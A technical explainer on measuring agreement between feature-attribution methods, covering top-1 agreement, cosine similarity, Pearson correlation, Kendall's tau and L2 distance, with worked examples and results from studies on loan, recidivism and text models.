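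*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) explained 27 wine-quality models from two model families. The models had similar accuracy, which is what makes them a Rashomon set. LIME gave all 27 the same top feature on essentially every test input. One of the paper's checks applies only to pairs of models with different top features, so with LIME it had almost no pairs to examine and returned a perfect 1.00, which the paper attributes to "the absence of divergence rather than active validation". With SHAP, the same check applied in 10 to 12 percent of cases. A high top-1 rate between attribution methods can likewise come from a dominant feature that leaves the methods little opportunity to disagree.

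### SHAP and LIME on loan applications

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a model that predicts loan default. They used a public dataset of 32,581 applications, with 17 input columns after encoding. They explained the model's predictions for 100 test applications with SHAP and 50 with LIME, and derived one overall ranking of the columns from each method.

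The two methods shared eight of their ten highest-ranked columns, compared with about six expected for two random sets of ten from 17. The order of the eight shared columns was much less similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 no relation and −1 reversed orders. With so few columns, this could easily be chance (p = 0.18). LIME's first column, which records whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP, and SHAP's first column, the loan amount as a share of income, ranked third under LIME.

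SHAP's top feature narrowly outranked the loan's grade, with an average absolute score of 0.083 against 0.077. That small margin can't explain why LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Part of the gap may arise because LIME's scores were regression coefficients and SHAP's were contributions. Home ownership was also split across several columns, which the rankings treated as separate features. The study compares one overall ranking from each method, so it provides a single top-1 disagreement and no rate over applicants. It does show that two methods can disagree seriously about the top feature even when their top tens largely overlap.

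This disagreement mattered in practice because Pratama and Tseng averaged the two methods' rescaled scores and passed the top four features to a small language model, which wrote a rationale for the loan officer. They concluded that averaging two rankings with different orders does not produce a consensus, and that the new order is an artefact of the rescaling. In the one application they audited, the rationale listed the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as raising the risk, although the combined scores for all three were negative. It also omitted the loan amount, which had by far the largest score. Checking whether the rationale named the top feature would have caught the omission but not the reversed signs. Pratama and Tseng note that one case can't establish how often such errors happen.

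### Different models, same predictions

Top-1 agreement can also be used to compare explanations of different models, to check whether two models that make the same decision do so for the same reasons. Disagreement then does not necessarily mean that the explanation method is flawed. The loan-default model combined five smaller models, four built from decision trees and one neural network. Pratama and Tseng explained each of them with SHAP, and the loan's grade and its size relative to income ranked in the top three for all five. In this case, changing the model affected the top of the ranking less than changing the explanation method did.

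Explanations agree less when the models they explain are less alike. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then used SHAP to explain test cases for which all five predicted the same class. Of the pairs of explanations, 76.8 percent differed in at least one of the top three features, and 8.0 percent had no top-three feature in common. When one model was tree-based and the other linear, 87.6 percent differed in at least one of the top three.

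These figures show how often two explanations have different sets of top three features, regardless of order, which is not the same as top-1 disagreement. Explanations with the top features A, B, C and A, B, D count as different although both rank A first, and A, B, C and C, B, A count as the same although their top-ranked features differ. The criterion is also strict. With ten features, two random sets of three would differ 99 percent of the time and have nothing in common 29 percent of the time, so the models agreed far more than chance would predict. The models also only had to predict the same class. One might put the probability at 0.55 and another at 0.95, so different attributions could both be correct.

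Thackshanaramana gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, in which two models have different top-ranked features for a defendant both rated high-risk. For XGBoost, a tree-based model, prior convictions ranked first with 38 percent of the attribution, followed by age with 24 percent. For logistic regression, age ranked first with 42 percent, followed by prior convictions with 29 percent. Both models still gave most of the weight to the same two features, and the cosine similarity of the full vectors is 0.875. The disagreement is more serious if the defendant is told only the main reason than if they are told the top two.

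White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, used top-1 match to study when classifiers agree on the top feature. He trained six classifiers on datasets where each item can have several labels. For every label, he fitted a simple linear model to each classifier's predictions and measured concentration, the largest absolute weight divided by the average absolute weight. He then checked whether the classifiers' internal scores ranked the same feature first, averaging over all 15 pairs and ten random seeds.

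On the two datasets with yes-or-no features, labels with higher concentration had less disagreement. The rank correlation between concentration and disagreement was −0.57 over 32 labels of Enron emails and −0.55 over 16 labels of Genbase, a genomics dataset. For one Enron label, where the largest weight was about ten times the average, three kinds of classifier ranked the same word first. For another, where the largest weight was under six times the average, the top 20 words of two classifiers had none in common.

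This fits the idea that top-1 agreement is more stable when one feature stands out. However, concentration is not the same as margin, because two equally dominant features give a high concentration and a margin of zero. White reports correlations but no match rates, so the results don't show how often the classifiers agreed. The internal scores were regression coefficients for some classifiers and feature importances for others, so the comparison changed the explanation method along with the model.

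Two classifiers can pick different features that carry almost the same information, so White did not use a plain top-1 match on the three datasets with continuous features. On two of them, he grouped features whose absolute correlation was above 0.7 and counted a match if both classifiers' top features fell in the same group. The link between agreement and concentration was weak and not statistically significant on these two datasets, with only 12 and 6 labels to test it on.

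The loan data contain a similar overlap. Interest rate and past defaults were among the strongest predictors in a logistic regression, but ranked only twelfth and sixteenth of 17 in the combined model, which relied on the loan's grade instead. Pratama and Tseng explain that the grade depends on both. A plain top-1 match would count "grade" and "interest rate" as different reasons, which may well be right for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

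## Cosine similarity

Top-1 agreement ignores every score below first place. Cosine similarity uses all the scores, and it suits methods that share a notion of importance but differ in overall scale. For two attribution vectors a and b with d features, the formula is:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_jb_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}b_j^2}}$$

Each vector can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, with one axis per feature. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

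In the loan example, the contributions were (6, −4, 0) and the gradient was (3, −2, 1). The products of matching entries are 18, 8 and 0, which sum to 26. The vectors have lengths √52 = 7.21 and √14 = 3.74, so the cosine is 26/26.98 = 0.96 and the angle is about 15.5 degrees. The cosine is below 1 only because of job tenure, the third feature. Without it, the gradient would be (3, −2), half of the contributions (6, −4), and the cosine would be 1.

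Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of either vector, but it changes slowly near 1, so high values make the agreement look closer than it is. The last column below shows the error that remains after scaling one vector to best fit the other, as a fraction of the other's length. This equals √(1 − cos²).

| Cosine | Angle | Remaining difference, as a share of the vector's length |
|---|---|---|
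| 0.99 | 8° | 14% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 31% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 44% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 87% |

### Differences in overall size

In the AND game, the leave-one-out scores are twice the Shapley values, yet their cosine similarity is 1. The difference in scale doesn't affect which feature matters more, but it is important when the scores are read as parts of the change in output.

A second measure can cover this gap. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of attributions for language models, compares results across different sample counts and random seeds. It requires a median cosine of at least 0.99 and a median relative distance of at most 0.10, where relative distance is the L2 distance divided by the length of the second vector. In the AND game, the relative distance from leave-one-out to Shapley is 1, so the pair passes the cosine test but fails the distance test. For any single pair, a relative distance of 0.10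 already guarantees a cosine of at least about 0.995. The cosine still helps diagnose a failure, since a high cosine with a large distance points to a difference in overall size. The paper describes its thresholds as operational choices, not general guarantees of quality.

### Vectors of zeros

Leave-one-out gives (0, 0) in the OR game. This vector has no direction, and the cosine formula divides zero by zero. Common software still returns a number. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.losses.CosineSimilarity* returns 0 whenever either vector is zero, according to its documentation. (This function is a training loss with the sign reversed, so −1 means the same direction.) PyTorch raises any vector length below 0.00000001 to that value, which also gives 0 for a zero vector. For very small attributions, this adjustment makes the cosine wrong. Two identical vectors with a length of one billionth get 0.01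 instead of 1, unless the researcher first multiplies both by a large constant.

Returning a cosine similarity of 0 when either attribution vector is zero makes the two attributions look unrelated. It also gives the wrong answer when both vectors are zero, because the methods then agree completely.

Suppose leave-one-out returns all zeros for 10 of 100 loan applicants, and its cosine with the Shapley values averages 0.90 for the other 90. Counting the cosine as 0 for those ten lowers the average to 0.81. Dropping them without saying so keeps the average at 0.90 but overstates the agreement, because the zeros come from redundant features, a case where the two methods differ most. It is better to report the average for the 90 applicants and, separately, how many applicants had one zero vector and how many had two.

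Attribution methods that use sampling rarely return exact zeros. If the true scores are all zero, the estimates are small random numbers, so the direction of the attribution vector is random too. A cosine similarity computed from that vector looks like any other value in the dataset, but it contains no information about whether the methods agree.

### One dominant feature

The attribution vectors (10, 1, 1, −1, −1) and (10, −1, −1, 1, 1) have opposite signs for four of the five features, but their cosine similarity is 0.92. Without the first feature, it is −1.

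Cosine multiplies scores together, so large scores count disproportionately. Suppose one feature has the same sign in both vectors and makes up the same share s of each vector's squared length. If c is the cosine computed from the remaining features, then:

$$\cos(a,b)=s+(1-s)\,c$$

The table applies this to a shared first feature of different sizes, followed by four features with scores of 1 or −1.

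| Score of the shared feature | Other features identical | Other features unrelated (c = 0) | Other features reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

This weighting is reasonable for checking whether the methods agree about most of the effect. It works poorly for a lender that must give several reasons for a refusal, because the second and third reasons barely affect the cosine similarity. Recomputing it without the largest feature shows whether the methods also agree about the remaining features.

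A single large score can also lower the cosine. If one method gives each of 100 features a score of 1, and another gives the same scores except for one score of 30, the cosine is 0.41 even though the methods match on 99 features.

### Scores for unrelated vectors

Two unrelated vectors with positive and negative scores that average zero have an expected cosine of 0. For vectors that point in random directions, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives a variance of exactly 1/d, where d is the number of features. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.32 for 10 features, 0.10 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. About 6 percent of unrelated pairs reach a cosine of 0.5 or more with 10 features, and practically none do with 100.

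*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) shows that the cosine similarity between random vectors with d entries is approximately normally distributed when d is large. Across 10,000 random pairs of embeddings with 300 entries each, the observed variance was 1/310, close to 1/d. The cosine similarity between attribution maps for images probably varies more than their pixel count implies, because neighbouring pixels often get similar scores, so a map has far fewer independent values than pixels.

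Non-negative scores have a much higher chance level. None of the products in the numerator can be negative, so nothing cancels. If the scores in both vectors come independently from the same distribution, then with many features the cosine approaches:

$$\frac{(\text{mean score})^2}{\text{mean squared score}}$$

| Distribution of the scores | Mean | Mean square | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
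| Half-normal (absolute values of normal scores) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

Taking absolute values can raise the cosine between unrelated vectors from about 0 to 0.64. This chance level is lower when the scores are more unequal. Signed scores can also have a chance level above 0. It is about 0.2 if the scores average half a standard deviation above zero, as may happen when most features increase the output.

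Geneticists face the same problem when they compare patterns of mutations in tumours, which are lists of counts. *Generating realistic null hypothesis of cancer mutational landscapes using SigProfilerSimulator* gives 0.75 as the average cosine similarity for two random non-negative vectors, which matches the uniform case. It treats a real and a simulated pattern as the same if their cosine is at least 0.85. With 1,536 or more entries, the probability of reaching 0.85 by chance was below one in a million, although 0.85 is only 40 percent of the way from 0.75 to 1.

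Real attributions seldom follow a textbook distribution, so researchers can estimate the chance level by shuffling one vector's scores among the features and recomputing the cosine many times. The average over all shuffles has an exact formula, where ā and b̄ are the mean scores:

$$c_0=\frac{d\,\bar a\,\bar b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Shuffling treats every feature as equally likely to be important, but some features, such as income, may matter for nearly everyone. A stricter baseline accounts for this by comparing one method's vector for an applicant with the other method's vector for a different applicant.

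### Pearson correlation

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two vectors after subtracting each vector's own mean from its entries. Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, describe this as moving the origin to the mean values. Their equations imply that the correlation is 0 exactly when the cosine equals c₀, the shuffled average. When both vectors have the same ratio of mean to length, the relation takes the same form as Cohen's kappa:

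$$\text{Pearson}=\frac{\cos(a,b)-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

A cosine of 0.85 with a chance level c₀ of 0.75 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.40. No single conversion works for every pair of vectors, because c₀ depends on them. For the citation records of 24 researchers across 279 papers, Egghe and Leydesdorff calculated that a correlation of 0 could correspond to cosines from 0.07 to 0.22.

Pearson correlation is attractive for non-negative scores because it corrects for chance. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends it over cosine for the related task of matching neurons in a network to the concepts that activate them, arguing that a neuron's average activation has no functional importance because the next layer can absorb it. Adding 1 to every activation reduced cosine's performance on a test from around 0.9 or higher to below 0.05 but did not affect the other measures.

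That argument doesn't apply to signed contributions, where zero means no effect. The vectors (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) have a Pearson correlation of 1, although the third feature raises the output according to one method and lowers it according to the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.38. If the scores satisfy completeness, adding a constant to each one also means they no longer sum to the total effect being explained.

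Adding features that both methods score as 0 can also change the Pearson correlation, but not the cosine. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.80 and a correlation of −1. With eight such features added, the cosine is still 0.80, but the correlation rises to 0.76. Blank image borders or unused columns can therefore change a Pearson result even when the scores of all other features stay the same.

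Pearson correlation is also unstable when a vector's entries barely vary. The correlation between (1.01, 1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1, 1.01) is −1, while their cosine is 0.9999. Changing the first vector by the same amount in the opposite direction gives (1.03, 1, 0.97), whose correlation with the first vector is 1. In the AND game, the entries of each vector are equal, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros and the correlation is undefined.

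### Cosine and the order of features

Cosine depends on the size of the scores, while Kendall's tau depends only on their order. For vectors without ties, tau is the share of feature pairs that both vectors put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, looked for a link between the two measures to help defend image classifiers against attribution attacks. In such an attack, imperceptible noise added to an image changes the attribution but not the predicted class. Researchers commonly evaluate defences with tau, but they can't train a network on it directly because it jumps when two features swap places and is otherwise flat.

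Earlier defences limited the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two attribution vectors. Wang and Kong illustrate the problem with this limit using three altered versions of one image. All three attribution maps are at an L1 distance of 0.7 from the original map, but their tau values differ drastically, and their cosine similarities rise and fall with tau. Maps at the same L1 distance can therefore rank features very differently, though one image can't show how often this happens.

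Their theorem concerns a random vector Y with positive entries and two fixed vectors, X and X′, with no negative entries. It assumes that a chain of changes leads from X to X′. Each step either swaps two entries or shrinks one, and no step increases the cosine with Y. Under these assumptions, expected tau cannot increase either:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)]$$

The expectation is an average over the vectors Y that meet the cosine condition. The theorem does not cover signed attributions, although Wang and Kong point out that researchers often take absolute values. Wang and Kong assume that the chain exists but do not prove it. Their numerical searches found a chain in at least 80 percent of cases with up to ten features.

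The theorem's inequality holds only on average, so it guarantees nothing for a single pair. For example, if Y = (3, 4) and X = (4, 3), shrinking the first entry of X in one step to get X′ = (1, 3) meets every condition and lowers the cosine with Y from 0.96 to 0.95. But tau rises from −1 to 1, because X puts the features in the opposite order from Y and X′ puts them in the same order. X and Y also have different top features, so a cosine of 0.96 does not guarantee the same top feature. The cosine needed for that depends on the margin.

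Wang and Kong also tested the link by adding a penalty of 1 − cosine to three existing training methods on three image datasets. After attribution attacks, tau was higher with the penalty in eight of the nine combinations, by 0.004 to 0.40. In the ninth, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16. The theorem doesn't predict the size of the gains.

### Checking approximations to Shapley values

Naudot and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the standard Shapley computation with methods that need less computation, on lists of symptoms. They also used it to calculate the value v(S) for each set of symptoms S. They embedded the model's answer for that set and its answer for the full list, then took the cosine between the two embeddings.

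Some of the methods need much less computation than others. Leave-one-out needs one call to the language model for the full list of symptoms and one for each omission. For ten symptoms, the paper's formulas imply the following numbers of calls.

| Method | Calls for ten symptoms |
|---|---|
| Standard Shapley computation | 10,240 |
| Shapley with stored answers | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three symptoms | 64 |
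| Leave-one-out | 11 |

Naudot and colleagues plot the similarities without listing the values, and they mainly discuss how stable each curve is between four and ten symptoms. A stable curve does not necessarily indicate close agreement, since a method could stay at 0.7 throughout. The similarity expected by chance is also probably well above 0, because removing a symptom usually moves the answer away from the original, so most leave-one-out scores and Shapley values should be positive. The leave-one-out curve may be unstable partly because the vectors are small. If several symptoms point to the same disease, omitting one hardly changes the answer, and randomness in the model's wording can then determine the direction of the vector.

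*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* checks its sampled Shapley values in simulations of an economy and a financial market, each run with five language models. The cosines below are averages over ten runs for three of the ten combinations of simulation and model.

| Simulation and model | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, GPT-4o mini | 0.931 | 0.973 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
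| Economy, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.976 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Market, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.663 | 0.950 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

At 1,000 samples, all ten averages were between 0.991 and 0.999. The lowest average had a standard deviation of 0.013, so at least one of the runs behind it must have fallen below 0.99.

The gap between the cosine and 1 also indicates whether sampling explains the error. For small angles, the gap is about half the squared angle, so it should shrink about tenfold with ten times as many samples, as the sampling variance does. With Llama in the market simulation, it fell from 0.050 at 100 samples to 0.005 at 1,000. With GPT-4o mini in the economy, it fell only from 0.027 to 0.009 over the same range, and then to 0.005 at 10,000. This decline is slower than sampling error alone would predict, but the ten runs vary too much to establish another cause.

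A cosine similarity of 0.99 still leaves a difference of 14 percent of the vector's length, which is enough to reverse the sign of a small score. The study's main analysis uses 1,000 samples and adds up the scores of individual actions by agent, time step and type of behaviour. Errors in those scores may cancel or accumulate in the totals. Comparing each agent's estimated total with its exact Shapley total would show which happens.

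## L2 distance

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an attribution vector, while L2 distance depends on both length and direction. If the two vectors are arrows from the origin, it is the length of the straight line between their tips. For an attribution vector a and a reference attribution r with d features, the formula is:

$$\|a-r\|=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}(a_j-r_j)^2}$$

Researchers often report either the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 distance divided by d, or the relative error, which is the L2 distance divided by the norm of the reference, ‖a − r‖/‖r‖.

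The loan gradient (3, −2, 1) differs from the contributions (6, −4, 0) by 3, 2 and 1. The squares of these differences sum to 14, so the distance is 3.74 and the MSE is 4.67. The contributions have a norm of 7.21, which makes the relative error 0.52. Some papers square the relative error, which gives 0.27 here. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) sums the squared errors over all features without dividing by the number of features and calls the result MSE.

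### When the size of the scores matters

The size of the scores matters when people read them as parts of a total. In the AND game, the leave-one-out scores add up to twice the change in output, and cosine similarity does not detect this. Checking the total is not enough either. The loan gradient and the contributions both sum to 2, but the gradient still has a relative error of 0.52. The error in the total is at most √d times the L2 distance, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and a distance of 0.1, the total can be wrong by up to 1.

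The size of attributions also matters when people compare them across inputs. Suppose income added 6 to one applicant's score and 3 to another's. A method that halves every attribution for the first applicant and doubles every attribution for the second will report 3 and 6. The cosine similarity with the true attributions is 1 for both applicants, but the method wrongly reports that income helped the second applicant more.

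L2 distance is most clearly justified when the scores estimate a defined quantity. If a feature's Shapley value is 0.5, an estimate of 0.25 is wrong even if the method also halved all the other scores. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, built models as sums of known effects so they could compare explanations with the true contributions. They used L2 distance to measure errors in size and cosine to measure errors in direction. To make the scores comparable, they first had to multiply LIME's coefficients by the feature values and add the average contributions back to the SHAP scores, which are measured relative to the average prediction.

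### Size and direction in one number

Multiplying out the squared distance gives ‖a‖² + ‖r‖² − 2a·r, and the dot product a·r equals ‖a‖‖r‖cos(a, r). Adding and subtracting 2‖a‖‖r‖ then separates size from direction:

$$\|a-r\|^2=\big(\|a\|-\|r\|\big)^2+2\,\|a\|\,\|r\|\,\big(1-\cos(a,r)\big)$$

The first term is zero when the vectors have the same length, and the second is zero when they point the same way. For the loan vectors, the first term is 12.04 and the second is 1.96. About 86 percent of the squared distance therefore comes from the gradient being too short.

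The distance alone does not reveal this split. All four vectors below are exactly 5 away from the reference (4, 3, 0).

| Vector | Cosine similarity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 0) | 1 | Every score is twice too large |
| (4, 3, 5) | 0.71 | The third feature has no effect but gets the highest score |
| (4, −2, 0) | 0.45 | The second feature has the wrong sign |
| (0, 0, 0) | Undefined | No feature has any effect |

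Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, use a similar formula that splits MSE into a gap between the means, a gap between the standard deviations and a term that depends on Pearson correlation. When they trained neural networks on eight regression datasets, the correlation between predictions and targets levelled off on all eight while the MSE kept falling, because training could still correct the mean and spread of the predictions. Tuning an attribution method to lower its MSE could likewise improve the size of the scores without getting their pattern right.

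A small enough relative error guarantees a similar direction. If the relative error e is below 1, the cosine is at least √(1 − e²), so a relative error of 0.5 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.87. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) uses this kind of bound, with the same condition, to extend its limits on L2 distance to cosine. A high cosine does not guarantee a small distance, because cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors.

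### Vectors of length 1

If a researcher first divides each vector by its norm, the lengths match and only the direction term remains:

$$\|a-r\|^2=2\,\big(1-\cos(a,r)\big)$$

When attribution vectors are scaled to unit length, the L2 distance between them runs from 0 for the same direction through 1.41 for right angles to 2 for opposite directions. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) points out that L2 distance between image embeddings has no upper limit, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. Scaling removes this difficulty, but it also removes all information about the vectors' original size. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) scales its attribution vectors this way and notes that cosine distance (1 − cosine) is then half the squared L2 distance.

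On any one input, the two measures must now rank methods in the same order. Their averages over several inputs can still rank them differently, as in this example with two methods and two inputs.

| | Cosines | Average cosine | L2 distances | Average L2 distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 and 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 and 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Method B | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

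Method B has a better average cosine than method A but a worse average distance. The distance rises steeply as the cosine first drops below 1 and more slowly after that, so two moderate errors add more to the average than one large error. Averaging the squared distances avoids the conflict because this always ranks the methods in the same order as the average cosine.

### Number of features, units and averages

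A thousand errors of 0.1 give an L2 distance of √(1000 × 0.01) ≈ 3.16, the same as a single error of 3.16. In the first case, every score is slightly off, and if the errors all have the same sign, the total is off by 100. In the second, 999 scores are exact and one may be useless. The largest absolute error differs between the two cases: it is 0.1 in the first and 3.16 in the second.

The distance also grows with the number of features. If every score has a typical error of 0.1, the distance is about 0.32 for 10 features and 3.16 for 1,000. Dividing the squared distance by d to get the MSE corrects for this, but unused features then make the agreement look better. Adding 97 unused columns, which both methods score as 0, lowers the MSE of the loan gradient from 4.67 to 0.14 and leaves the distance at 3.74.

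Carmichael and Scheirer's results on about 2,000 synthetic models show why it helps to use a second measure alongside L2 distance. Average L2 distance from the true contributions rose with the number of features, which could have happened even if the error per feature had stayed the same. But cosine distance also rose, so the explanations were getting worse in direction too. LIME seemed to improve with more features, but it had produced explanations for only 39 percent of the models, and the many-feature models it could explain were simple.

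Changing the units of the output also changes the distance. A model that predicts house prices in dollars produces distances 1,000 times as large as the same model predicting in thousands of dollars. Neither the units nor padding with zeros affects relative error.

Averaging L2 distances over inputs creates another problem. Suppose the reference vectors of 99 applicants have length 1 and that of one applicant has length 100. Method A is off by 10 percent for every applicant. Method B is right for the applicant whose vector has length 100 and off by 100 percent for the other 99.

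| | Average squared distance | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| Method B | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Method B does slightly better on average squared distance, because a single applicant contributes 99 percent of method A's total. Relative error counts all applicants equally, but it inflates small errors when the reference vector is short. If an applicant's reference vector has length 0.01, a sampling error of 0.1 gives a relative error of 10. If the reference vector is all zeros, the relative error is undefined.

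### Why smaller scores can do better

Making a method's scores too small can reduce its L2 distance from the reference vector r, unless the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. If the method's vector has cosine similarity c with r and is rescaled to length t, the squared distance is t² + ‖r‖² − 2tc‖r‖. For positive c, this is smallest when t = c‖r‖, which leaves a relative error of √(1 − c²).

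| Cosine | Relative error at the reference's length | Best length, as a share of the reference's | Relative error at the best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.00 |

The distance from a vector of zeros to the reference is the reference's norm, so its relative error is 1. A vector with the same norm as the reference has a larger error than this whenever its cosine similarity to the reference is below 0.5. In the OR game, leave-one-out returns (0, 0), which is 0.71 from the Shapley values. A method that returned (1, 0) would have the same distance, although it would identify one of the two features that matter and its scores would add up to the output.

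Weather forecasters call this problem the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the storm was and once where the forecast put it, while a forecast with no storm is penalized only once. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that leaving out a weather feature becomes the better strategy once the uncertainty about its position exceeds roughly half the feature's wavelength. According to *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), training on MSE therefore encourages models to produce unrealistically smooth forecasts.

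The same arithmetic applies to attribution maps for images. If the reference gives a score of 1 to a single pixel and a method gives it to the adjacent pixel instead, the squared distance is 2. A blank map is closer, at 1, and a blurred map that spreads the score evenly over ten pixels, including the correct one, is closer still, at 0.90.

Shrinking the estimates can lower the MSE even when the estimator is unbiased. Suppose a Shapley value is 1 and its estimates have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the MSE is 1. Halving every estimate cuts the MSE to 0.5, of which 0.25 is variance and 0.25 is squared bias. But the halved scores no longer add up to the change in output, and more sampling does not remove the bias. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* reports squared bias and variance separately over 100 repetitions, which would show the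 bias that shrinking adds. It also uses Spearman's rank correlation to check the order of the features.

### Squared error in Shapley benchmarks

Researchers who develop faster ways to estimate Shapley values commonly use mean squared error (MSE), partly because it is closely related to the number of samples needed. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that for many existing estimators the main part of the MSE is a variance divided by the number of samples. An estimator with half the variance therefore needs about half as many model evaluations to reach the same MSE. The researchers also use this formula to design an estimator that fits a simple function to the model's outputs, computes that function's Shapley values exactly, and samples only to correct for the difference between the function and the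 model. Both the function and the sampling probabilities are chosen to minimise the predicted MSE.

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) report squared relative error in their main results, rather than how well each method solves KernelSHAP's regression, because it is "more interpretable". Their method, Leverage SHAP, changes which sets of features KernelSHAP samples so that every set size gets the same total weight. They prove an upper bound on Leverage SHAP's squared relative error. The bound falls with more samples and rises when a sum of separate feature effects fits the model's output poorly.

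They tested the methods on eight datasets. The results below are for one of them, Communities, with ten model evaluations per feature. Optimised KernelSHAP is the version in the widely used SHAP software library. The middle column is the square root of the first.

| Method | Median squared relative error | Median relative error | Mean squared relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.088 | 0.30 | 0.118 |
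| Optimised KernelSHAP | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.014 |

Squaring a relative error below 1 makes it smaller, so a squared relative error of 0.009 means the typical estimate is still off by about 10 percent of the reference's length. Musco and Witter's main result, a reduction of about 50 percent in squared error compared with the optimised version, corresponds to a distance only about 29 percent shorter.

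The paper reports medians and quartiles because the errors were so uneven that the mean minus one standard deviation was below zero. For plain KernelSHAP on the small Iris dataset, the mean squared relative error was 0.033, more than 100 times the median of 0.00026. About a quarter of the runs had errors above the mean, and the half with the smallest errors contributed almost nothing to it.

Some benchmarks use mean absolute error, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *SkillShapley* to score estimates of how much each step in a set of written instructions helps a language-model agent. They measured each combination of steps on only three tasks, so its success rate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They argue that near-zero error is unrealistic in this setting, and that users need estimates good enough to decide which steps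 to keep. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports mean absolute error alongside cosine similarity, agreement on the top features and the error in the total. Its benchmark checks whether a program reproduces values that a formula gives exactly, so mean absolute error is useful because it would reveal a bug that doubled every score, which cosine similarity would not detect.

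### Repeated runs of KernelSHAP

L2 distance can also measure how much a sampling-based method's explanations vary between repeated runs. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 20 networks to classify AG News stories by topic. They explained each network's output for each of 300 texts ten times with the same settings, then averaged the L2 distances between all pairs of the ten explanations. The table shows the averages over the 20 networks.

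| Samples per explanation | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64,800 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 334,000 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 6,390,000 | 0.022 |
| 150 | 1.71 | 0.018 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.012 |

The KernelSHAP distances in the first three rows are impossibly large for true Shapley values. The networks output probabilities, and a Shapley value is an average of differences between probabilities, so it must lie between −1 and 1. For a text of 43 words, the average length in this dataset, the L2 distance between two vectors of such values is at most about 13.

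The likely cause is that KernelSHAP fits a regression with one coefficient per feature, which has no unique solution when there are too few distinct samples. Results on the three tables of numerical data that Müller and colleagues also tested fit this explanation. With 16 features, 25 samples gave a distance of 0.61. With 30 features, the distance was 82,800 at 25 samples and 0.45 at 50. With 34 features, it was still 1,810 at 50 samples and fell to 0.20 at 75. The default in Captum, the software library they used, was 25 samples.

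The apparent rise from 25 to 100 samples on AG News probably means little. At 100 samples, the standard deviation across networks was 11.5 million, almost twice the mean. For one network, a single text with a distance of 1.9 billion would raise the average above 6 million even if the other 299 explanations were perfectly stable. However, because L2 distance has no upper limit, it made the failure easy to see. Cosine similarity between two failed runs would have been an unremarkable number between −1 and 1, which a reader could have mistaken for ordinary disagreement.

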